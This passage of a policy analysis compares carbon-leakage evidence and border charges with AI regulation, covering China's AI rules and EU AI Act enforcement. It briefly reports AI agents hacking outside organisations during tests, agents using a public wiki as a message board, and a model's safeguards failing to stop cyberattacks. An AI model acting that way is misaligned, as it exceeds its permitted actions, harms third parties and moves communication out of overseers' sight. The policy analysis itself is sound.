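European exporters have a different complaint. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, points out that the charge does not help them in foreign markets, where their competitors may pay no carbon price. ERT, a lobby group for large European companies, wants full free allowances for exports and a phase-out that ends well after 2034 (ERT, 2026).

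India and South Africa object that the EU is acting unilaterally. According to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), the dispute intensified again at the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. Their objection has some legal basis, since the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own climate policies. Pirlot argues that border charges are hard to reconcile with this freedom because they push every exporter towards the same carbon price.

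### What models forecast and what economists found

The early estimates of leakage came from models of world trade. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, combined 310 estimates from 25 such studies:

| | Typical range of leakage | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Without a border charge | 5% to 25% | 14% |
| With a border charge | −5% to 15% | 6% |

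When the rate is negative, emissions fall abroad as well. The two means differ by 8 percentage points, but the scenarios behind them also differ in ways other than the border charge. Holding those other differences constant, Branger and Quirion found that a border charge reduces leakage by 6 percentage points.

The highest estimate was 41%, so none of the models predicted that leakage would cancel out the policy's emissions cuts. Leakage was lower when more countries took part and higher when they made deeper cuts. It also rose with the Armington elasticity, a measure of how readily buyers replace home goods with foreign ones. Modellers have to assume a value for this elasticity, which matters for the same reason as the closeness of a foreign substitute in the earlier AI example.

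Studies of what happened after the carbon price began in 2005 mostly found less leakage. In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2017) calculated the carbon embodied in European manufacturing trade and tested whether the cost of the EU's carbon price had changed trade flows. They tried four measures of how strict the policy was and found no evidence of leakage.

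A company that already has factories on several continents should find it easiest to move production. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, therefore studied 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, 261 of which were subject to the EU carbon price. Europe's share of a company's emissions did not fall faster in the regulated group, and the researchers rule out a leakage rate above 14%. This is compatible with the models, whose average forecast is also 14%. The study's method cannot detect leakage that occurs when a European company loses sales to an unrelated foreign one.

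Colmer and colleagues had more detailed data on 4,201 French manufacturers, including their fuel use, finances and imports. They matched firms under the carbon price with similar firms outside it and compared how each group had changed since 2000. The regulated firms cut emissions by 14% in the first trading period, from 2005 to 2007, and by 16% in the second, which ran to 2012. They had no detectable loss of output or jobs, and appear to have invested in cleaner equipment. Imports did not rise significantly, and even the largest increase the researchers considered plausible would explain at most a tenth of the fall in emissions per unit of output. The main result is somewhat fragile, because the effect on emissions was not statistically significant under a stricter way of matching firms, which nearly halved the sample.

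### Why measured leakage was low

These studies covered years when the carbon price put little pressure on firms. Allowances rose above €30 at first, lost half their value in April 2006 when it emerged that regulators had issued too many, and were almost worthless by the end of 2007. They recovered to €30 in 2008 but fell to between €8 and €15 for the rest of the second trading period. Manufacturers also got most of their allowances free. The studies are good evidence that a modest price with generous compensation causes little leakage, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a high price without compensation.

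Later data support this objection. *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025) tracks where French manufacturers bought their materials up to 2019. This captures a carmaker that switches to foreign steel, which a study of steelmakers alone could miss. The share of imports from outside the EU rose from 29.7% to 34% for carbon-priced materials, measured against materials that the carbon price did not affect. The effect became significant only from 2013. *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, a study of trade between countries, also finds some leakage. The shift in imports shows that the earlier finding of no leakage depended partly on the period studied, although a shift of about four percentage points is not a leakage rate.

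Coster and colleagues also simulated a carbon price of €100. The price alone reduced emissions from making French firms' materials by 0.42% and made manufactured goods 0.87% more expensive. With a matching border charge as well, those emissions fell by 3.07%, about seven times as much, but manufactured goods became 1.42% more expensive. The simulation covers only France, so it cannot show the effect on world emissions.

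Low carbon prices are probably only part of the reason for the low leakage. Steel mills are also expensive and hard to move, and cement is heavy to ship. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite research on German multinationals which found that the carbon price encouraged investment abroad, but mainly by firms with relatively little fixed equipment. An AI developer's data centres are as hard to move as a steel mill, but its customers can quickly switch to a foreign model. The low leakage from carbon pricing is therefore weak evidence that an AI rule would drive little business abroad.

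### The attempt to charge foreign airlines

The EU had already tried to make foreign companies pay its carbon price. From January 2012 it required airlines to hand in allowances for the emissions from every flight that landed at or left an EU airport. The allowances had to cover the whole journey, so an airline flying from San Francisco to Paris owed them even for emissions over Canada and the Atlantic. The cost was small at first, because the EU gave airlines 85% of the allowances free.

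American airlines sued, and in December 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against them. The court reasoned that the scheme applied only to aircraft that used EU airports, which put them under EU jurisdiction. The EU could therefore count emissions from the whole flight in calculating what the airline owed.

Foreign governments kept resisting the scheme after the EU won in court. In February 2012 China barred its airlines from joining without government permission, and Airbus's parent company said China was holding up orders for dozens of aircraft. In November 2012 President Obama signed a law that let the US transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply. That month the European Commission proposed suspending the charge on flights to and from the rest of the world, officially to give the UN's aviation agency time to agree on a global scheme. The EU has since extended the exemption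 several times, but it still applies the charge to flights within Europe.

The UN agency agreed on its scheme in 2016. Under the scheme, airlines buy credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere, but only for emissions above a baseline, now 85% of the 2019 level. It doesn't cap airlines' emissions. Countries can choose whether to take part until 2027, and China stayed out of the voluntary phase.

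The EU had less leverage than the United States and Britain had over Japanese banks in 1987. European airlines needed airports in New York and Beijing just as much as foreign airlines needed European ones, and the EU faced the American and Chinese governments at once. The CBAM is harder to defy in this way because it places the legal duty on the importer. China could forbid a steelmaker to disclose its emissions, but the European buyer would still have to pay a charge based on the default value. A government regulating foreign AI might likewise do better to place the duty on the domestic company that hosts or resells the model.

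### A border charge for AI

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, among others, has brought climate policy into the debate about AI. To copy the EU's border charge for AI, a government would need a quantity to charge for and a place to collect the money. The EU has both, because it can charge for carbon by the tonne and steel comes through a port. AI risk has no such unit. Computing power is a poor substitute, because two models trained with the same amount of it can differ greatly in how readily they would help someone make a weapon.

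A government could instead charge foreign developers the cost of complying with the rule. If safety tests cost home developers $20 million, a foreign developer that had skipped them could pay $20 million to enter the market. But the home developer may lose more from the three months it spent waiting, and the charge would not make up for that delay. The charge would also let the foreign developer sell an untested model. Paying can be an acceptable alternative to cutting carbon because a tonne saved elsewhere makes up for a tonne emitted, but a safe model elsewhere does not make up for a dangerous one. A market-access condition, which makes the foreign developer run the tests before it can sell, therefore suits most AI safety rules better than a charge.

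A government can easily collect a border charge on a foreign AI model when customers pay for access, because it can tax the payments. If people download an open-weight model for free, the charge is difficult to collect because there is no sale to tax or shipment to stop.

A steel mill that loses its European orders makes less steel, but an AI developer shut out of one market can still sell the same model in others. The developer would build a safer model only if the lost market were valuable enough to justify the cost. Even then, it could sell the safer model in that market and a different one everywhere else, much as Chinese steelmakers could reserve their cleanest steel for Europe.

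### Carbon markets for computing power

Some researchers propose a market for computing power modelled on the carbon market. Bornstein and Bedi would give AI companies tradable allowances for the electricity they use to run models for customers. Their aim is efficiency and lower emissions, not safety. They worry that companies would relocate if they had to buy the allowances, a problem they call "AI leakage", so they would hand out the allowances free under the formula the EU uses for steel.

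They support the scheme with a simple model. A company chooses the amount of computing, x, that minimises x^(−k) + ax. The first term is its AI's error, k sets how quickly more computing reduces that error, and a is the cost of each unit of computing. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If the company must also buy allowances at b per unit, the best choice becomes (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is always smaller. For example, with k = 1 and an allowance price three times the cost of computing, the company uses half as much computing.

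The company in this model has no competitors and nowhere to move, so the result cannot show whether free allowances would prevent leakage. A company that does more computing gets more allowances, so the scheme rewards efficiency more than it limits the total. Bornstein and Bedi leave out training because they think a cap on it would be unrealistic and harm research. They acknowledge the objections that regulation can slow growth and burden small companies, and that national security may require very large-scale AI.

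In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes that a regulator cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits for it. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and those with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same run. This would give developers a financial reason to be careful, which a plain limit on computing would not.

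Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and that regulators would have to decide which runs count as high-stakes, stop developers from splitting them up, and keep the monitoring from becoming surveillance. The evaluators would also have to express their judgement about safety as a number, which again raises the problem that there is no unit for measuring it. Developers might exploit the ratings as banks exploited the Basel Accord's risk weights.

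A cap in one country would also leave foreign developers free to train without limit. Pirlot's analysis of climate law suggests that such leakage would stop mattering under a binding ceiling on world emissions, because production could still move but total emissions could not exceed the ceiling. A worldwide cap on training would contain leakage in the same way, provided that governments could detect training outside it. Christoph suggests that coalitions of countries recognise one another's audits, which would make compliance cheaper for their own developers but would not bind developers in other countries.

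## China's own rules for AI developers

Chinese developers face rules of their own, though people who fear losing ground to China often assume otherwise. A company must pass a government security assessment before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The assessment deals mainly with the content that people in China will see. Chinese law has much weaker requirements for preventing a model from helping someone build a weapon, and it hardly applies to models that Chinese companies sell or give away abroad.

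### The rules in force

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship. It first regulated recommendation algorithms, such as the one that picks the next video in a feed, then deepfakes and chatbots. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes this sequence and the newest regulation, which covers humanlike AI.

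| Rule | Date | Whom it binds | Duty before release | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Services that select or rank content | Security assessment and registration, if the service can shape public opinion | The CAC has 30 working days to register a complete filing |
| Synthetic content | January 2023 | Services that generate or alter text, images, sound or video | The same | The same |
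| Generative AI | August 2023 | Chinese and foreign providers serving the public in China | A stricter security assessment, plus registration | Considerable, but no firm figure |
| Labelling | September 2025 | Providers and online platforms | Build in visible labels and hidden ones in the file data | Engineering work only |
| Ethics review | Spring 2026 | Companies, universities and research institutes | An ethics committee reviews the project, and experts review some high-risk ones | Depends on the committee |
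| Humanlike AI | July 2026 | AI companions and similar services | Safety assessment and a report to the provincial regulator | Time to prepare the report |

The generative AI assessment is the most demanding. It applies to services that can shape public opinion, which would include any popular chatbot. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang described it in 2024 as a licensing requirement that no other country had. She cites lawyers who found that it took considerable time but gives no figure, so the time is hard to compare with, say, a three-month delay for safety testing in the United States.

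Part of the assessment checks that a model's output fits socialist values (Taipei Times, 2024). A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks to check, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

The regulation on humanlike AI covers services that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. It exempts customer service, work assistants and education. Providers must repeat the safety assessment when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and app stores must check that they have. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner, and they must step in when a user seems suicidal. Provincial regulators review the assessment reports once a year, so a company can probably launch without waiting for their response.

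Ethics review can start much earlier, before a project goes ahead. A company's own committee can do the first review, which limits the expected delay. The effect will probably depend on details that still have to be worked out, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

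### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

None of these regulations specifically requires a developer to find out whether its model could help with a biological weapon or escape human control. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes regulators who focus on content and developers who treat safety as a matter of compliance.

Chinese leaders have begun to talk about more serious risks from AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping made his first known reference to losing control of AI, though DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that he may not share the concerns of safety researchers abroad. By September the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was also warning of loss of control and biological risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

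China's closest equivalent to a code on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, from a national standards committee called TC260. The third edition, released in September 2026, extends to open-source models and to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. This edition is probably not mandatory, although Mills (2026) describes it that way in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. The first edition was non-binding guidance, as Mark (2024) explains in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, and a standards committee cannot fine anyone. The framework could still shape later law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the 2025 edition, which Alibaba and Huawei helped with, might become a foundation for future policy.

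A general AI law seems some way off. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI, but AI Safety in China found no new legal requirements in it. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted an AI law, but two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that it was too early for one. In November officials said they were preparing safety standards covering development to deployment, partly because AI might escape human control. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable for these standards. No Chinese rule limits how fast a developer may make its models more capable.

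### Internal models, exports and published weights

The CAC's regulations apply to services for the public in China. Latham & Watkins thinks internal use and research probably fall outside the rules on humanlike AI, and the generative AI regulation also focuses on public services. A developer could therefore train a much more capable model and use it to speed up its own research without a CAC assessment. Ethics review might catch such a project, but it was not designed to control how far ahead a developer gets in AI capability.

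The CAC's assessment also doesn't cover a service that a Chinese company sells only in Brazil. China may soon control some AI exports, though mostly to protect its technology and its own security. In October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports and requiring registration before export, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, key infrastructure or core government work. It would also cover technology for generating malware.

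If the government adopts the draft unchanged, foreign customers, including American companies, could keep using most Chinese models much as they do now. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft excludes access through an API, which lets a customer's software use a model running on the developer's computers. It also exempts technology that is already public through open source. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November.

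As of August 2026 China did not bar developers from publishing a model's weights either, although it could easily do so. Webster (2026) suggests several reasons in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Running the largest open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone who used one to organise dissent would still have to reach people through closely monitored platforms. The models also win users and goodwill abroad. And officials may think they have time to react to new dangers, because leading Chinese models are roughly six months behind American ones and the Americans would probably meet those dangers first. They would have less time if American development slowed.

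Support for limits on advanced AI models is growing in China. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Chen Bing. Under the proposal, developers would only have to file basic models with regulators. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not publish the most sensitive ones. The commerce ministry has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, but such limits have not yet become law.

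### How strictly China enforces its rules

Zhang argues that China is lenient on purpose. The government funds AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to hold them back. American chip controls and a weak economy made it even less willing to do so. In her view, the recent AI laws gave the Chinese public little protection and mainly signalled support for the industry. This leniency could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, though she warns that it could also lead to accidents.

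Madeline Carr, who studies the politics of cybersecurity, argues in Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* that China already has an extensive framework for regulating AI risks. She disputes that global governance must start from rules written by the United States and its allies.

Chinese regulators have listened to companies. They dropped some of the hardest demands in the generative AI rules after companies complained. In the 2026 rules on humanlike AI, they replaced a requirement that a person take over high-risk conversations, such as those about suicide, with a looser requirement to intervene, but they also strengthened protections for children. The largest fine under those rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a trivial amount for a big developer.

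Regulators can also shut a service down, which is a much more serious threat than the fines. In 2023 they told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms, and had Apple remove more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), enforcement intensified in 2026, particularly over labelling. That year the CAC sanctioned the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI, both owned by ByteDance, one of China's largest AI developers.

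China's leniency toward its technology companies can end quickly. Zhang describes a crackdown from 2020 to 2022 so abrupt that it frightened off investors. An American company that loses customers to leniently regulated Chinese competitors today could not be sure whether that leniency would last.

The disagreement is partly about which risks matter. Carr is right that China has an extensive system, and regulators enforce the parts that concern content. But the American employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the means to slow AI development, which China's system does not provide. Chinese regulators have few binding rules on catastrophic risks.

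### What Chinese developers do voluntarily

Some Chinese developers have taken safety precautions that they had no specific legal duty to take. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk.

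These are modest counterexamples to the view that market competition prevents companies from holding back, since both companies gave something up while their rivals were free to continue. They may also have been trying to head off regulation. Moonshot made its announcement about a week after the government proposed the export controls, and Zhipu had already been in talks with the commerce ministry.

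Other evidence is less encouraging. Webster cites an analysis by the American and British governments, which found that the safeguards on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese labs were making their open models better at cyber tasks while some American labs slowed releases over security risks. American labs could lose their technical lead this way. Zhipu says its work helps defenders and that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws.

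Chinese companies publish too little for outsiders to judge properly how much testing they do. Thirteen of them have signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to AI Safety in China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a detailed safety policy, but it is a research institute some way from the frontier. A forum writer in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* rates the safety and transparency of China's frontier companies below even those of Elon Musk's xAI. The writer also guesses that there is less than a one in five chance that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, privately runs state-of-the-art tests for dangerous capabilities.

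Chinese researchers publish a great deal on AI safety. Concordia AI's database holds more than 700 technical papers from April 2023 to November 2025, many from universities and state laboratories. This work is useful, but a customer can't learn from a paper on how AI agents fail whether a particular company tested its latest model before releasing it.

Concordia AI also tests models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had not. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, as several models crossed a key threshold. Its monitor also covers American models, so these results do not show that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones.

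### Which Western duties have a Chinese counterpart

A Western requirement to label AI-generated content would put developers at little disadvantage to their Chinese competitors, who have had to label it at home since 2025. The same is true of rules protecting children from AI companions, where China goes as far as banning virtual partners. A Western government that required chatbots to register before launch would be adopting a rule China already has.

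China has no close counterpart to the duties that California and the EU impose on developers over catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage such risks and to report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. The EU has related duties for the most capable models. China has guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, but they mention frontier risks only briefly. The difference in burden is probably small, because writing reports takes staff and money but does not necessarily delay a model. Compulsory testing that takes months would make the difference much larger, and a legal limit on the pace of development would make it larger still.

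Chinese developers must also follow foreign rules when they sell abroad, so a duty that applies to everyone selling in Europe narrows the regulatory difference between them and their competitors there, whatever Chinese law requires. In *China's AI firms hit fragmented global rules as overseas expansion gathers pace*, executives told Wu that China's data rules gave them a clear baseline, while European requirements often lengthened preparations and raised costs. Few overseas projects had been blocked outright.

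The Cyberspace Administration of China's assessment covers only services in China, whereas an American requirement to test a model before any release would delay sales everywhere. The difference is therefore greatest in countries with few AI rules of their own.

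## The EU AI Act and developers outside the EU

The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that wants European customers, so one in Hangzhou or San Francisco has to meet the same requirements as one in Paris. The Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the duties on frontier models only since 2 August 2026, so there are just four months of enforcement to judge the Act by.

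### How the Act reaches abroad

Article 2 of the Act, which the ETO AGORA database of AI laws reproduces, covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is. A general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT. Giving a model away can also count as placing it on the market if the developer does so as part of its business.

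Article 2 also covers foreign companies that provide or use an AI system whose output is used in the EU. Suppose a German employer sends job applications to a firm in India, which ranks them with software that nobody sells in Europe. The employer uses the ranking in Germany, so the Act applies to the Indian firm. The aim, according to Recital 22, an explanatory passage before the Act's articles, is "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation" (quoted in Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Policy*). The recital refers to output that a company intends for use in the EU, so the Act might not apply to a foreign firm that didn't know where its output would be used.

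The rule on output applies to AI systems, meaning finished products, but not to the models inside them. A Chinese developer that sells a frontier model only in Brazil therefore has no duties under the Act as a model provider, however dangerous the model is.

A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before entering the market. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must stop representing a provider that it believes is breaking the Act. This gives the Commission a contact in the EU, but there may not be any assets there for it to seize.

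### Duties, thresholds and fines

The Act exempts an open model from some duties if its licence lets anyone use, modify and share it, and if the developer publishes the weights and basic information about the design. Yew and colleagues point out that the Act does not precisely define a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers that come with the most capable models.

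| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open model | Systemic-risk model, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office and for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for a foreign provider | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment and testing, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

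The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026). That is a tenth of the threshold in the former American executive order. The Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk on grounds such as their number of users (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024).

Developers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or in their own way. The Act sets no waiting period before release, so its burden is much closer to that of a reporting law than that of a compulsory pause.

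The largest fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Under Article 93 it can order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission normally holds talks with the provider before issuing such an order. If the provider offers commitments in those talks, the Commission can make them binding.

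A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers took effect (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The Indian firm in the example above therefore has another year to comply. The amendments rolled back nothing already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so the duties on general-purpose models stand. The amendments also made the Act stricter in places. They ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent from 2 December 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), and they give the AI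 Office oversight of some products built on general-purpose models (Simmons & Simmons, *AI View*, 2026).

### DeepSeek in Europe

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, runs a free chatbot and publishes the weights of its models. Its duties in Europe depend on how much computing it used to train each model. A common rule of thumb estimates this by multiplying the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for its V3 model, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a third of the threshold.

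V3 therefore looks like an ordinary model. If its licence is open enough, DeepSeek needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. It has until August 2027 to produce them, because the Act gives extra time for models already on the market in August 2025. A newer model trained with a little over three times as much computing power would cross the threshold, and DeepSeek would then need a representative, safety tests and incident reports, whether or not it published the weights. The Act has no threshold of 70 billion parameters, although Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary, uses one.

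DeepSeek was not on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code of Practice, published in August 2025. Most large American developers were, though Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter. It is unclear whether DeepSeek has signed since, or whether it has a representative under the Act. Huxiu reports that no Chinese model developer was among the roughly 190 signatories of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. Lenovo was the only Chinese signatory Huxiu could name.

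Europe's data-protection authorities dealt with DeepSeek first, under a privacy law that also covers foreign companies. In January 2025 the Italian authority asked what DeepSeek did with Italians' data. When the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, the authority ordered it to stop processing the data. That June, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because DeepSeek was sending users' data to China without adequate protection.

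The Berlin commissioner turned to two American companies because she had so little power over the Chinese one. App stores are effective at blocking an app, but they cannot stop a business from running the published weights on its own servers, in which case no data goes to China. Some European businesses are doing this to save money. Huxiu cites Floxy, an Estonian company that cut its AI costs by about 92% when it moved to V3, and Siemens, which is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its engineering software. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reports that regulators worry about companies taking on risks they do not know about, partly because other "open-source" software may depend on Chinese models.

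The Commission's July 2025 guidelines address one version of this problem. If a developer clearly prohibits use of its model in the EU, a company that still builds the model into a product for Europe takes on the developer's duties. The licences of several of Tencent's Hunyuan models include such a ban. The guidelines thus shift the duties to a company that the Commission can reach, much as the EU's carbon border charge falls on the importer. But a small software firm in Tallinn would probably struggle to document how Tencent trained a model.

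### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. He infers from the requests that the Office now assumes companies have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code or complied in another way.

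The EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the requests could lead to formal investigations, and the Commission did not name the recipients. Cornelißen reports that most went to firms that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. DeepSeek could well be one of them. Fortune (2026) lists it with OpenAI among the companies that 38 new AI Office staff would monitor.

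Publicly known enforcement has concerned American companies. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases", and the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed requests to both companies about agents that had hacked outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first enforcement test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and a model under test may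 not be on any market yet.

In late November the Commission was still asking questions about how many incidents there had been and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from campaigners and researchers who want the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also object that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

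Enforcing the Act would take staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The Brussels effect

A company that has changed a product for Europe may find it cheaper to sell the changed version everywhere than to maintain two. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect, following Anu Bradford. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) distinguish this de facto effect on companies from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the EU's law. Either effect would reduce leakage, because companies would then follow similar rules in countries outside the EU, such as Brazil.

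They set five conditions for the effect on companies:

- The EU market is large enough that firms would rather comply than leave.
- The EU's rules are stricter than other countries' in at least some respects, since otherwise there is nothing to export.
- The EU has the expertise and resources to write workable rules and enforce them.
- Customers do not readily go elsewhere when compliance makes a product dearer or worse.
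- Two versions cost more to build and maintain than one.

In 2022, before the Act had any duties for general-purpose models, Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect was likely for some high-risk products, such as medical devices, and possible for what they called foundation models.

The cost of keeping two versions of a model helps extend the benefits of EU safety testing to customers outside Europe. A developer usually sells the same trained model everywhere, so once it has tested that model for Europe, a customer in Ohio gets a tested model too. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. In July 2026 OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work lines up with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

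It is hard to tell how much of this the EU caused. American developers would probably be doing much of this testing anyway because of their own safety policies and California's law. They have been slower to meet duties that are new to them. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that leading commercial developers were behind on the required summaries of training data, while the open-source company Hugging Face had already published detailed ones.

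Companies can also keep a product out of Europe, which takes much less work than building a second version. Apple held back its main AI features from European iPhones until spring 2025. Meta's April 2025 licence for Llama 4 denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. These cases are limited evidence against the AI Act, because Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and Meta's earlier complaints were mainly about privacy rules. They do show that companies can withhold a feature or a licence from the EU even when the underlying model is the same.

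For Chinese developers, several of the conditions look doubtful. Market size matters less to a company that releases its model weights for free, because it has little European revenue to lose. European customers are willing to switch suppliers over price, and the AI Office may not have enough staff to pursue a company with no office in Europe. Tencent's licences suggest that some Chinese developers would rather nominally exclude Europe than comply.

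There is some evidence that other governments are adopting laws similar to the EU's. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to borrow more from the EU than the United States would, but China's duty to label AI-generated content took effect eleven months before the EU's.

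### Whether other governments will go along

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, expect no Brussels effect for AI. They agree that the effect occurs when governments don't much care about the outcome. After the EU required a common charging port, Apple put it on iPhones everywhere, and no country insisted on the old one. They think other states care too much about leading in AI to accept rules from Brussels. They predict a patchwork of national regimes with occasional cooperation, in which some countries accept worse models in return for an advantage over their rivals.

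Governments' actions in 2026 fit this prediction. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the US government opposes international AI rules as a threat to innovation. In June the Trump administration briefly put export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, and Huxiu reports that Fable 5 went offline worldwide for a short time. This persuaded some European companies that American suppliers were unreliable and made Chinese open models more attractive to them. Huxiu also warns that if Chinese developers pursue the EU market, the Chinese government might respond by restricting the export of their weights.

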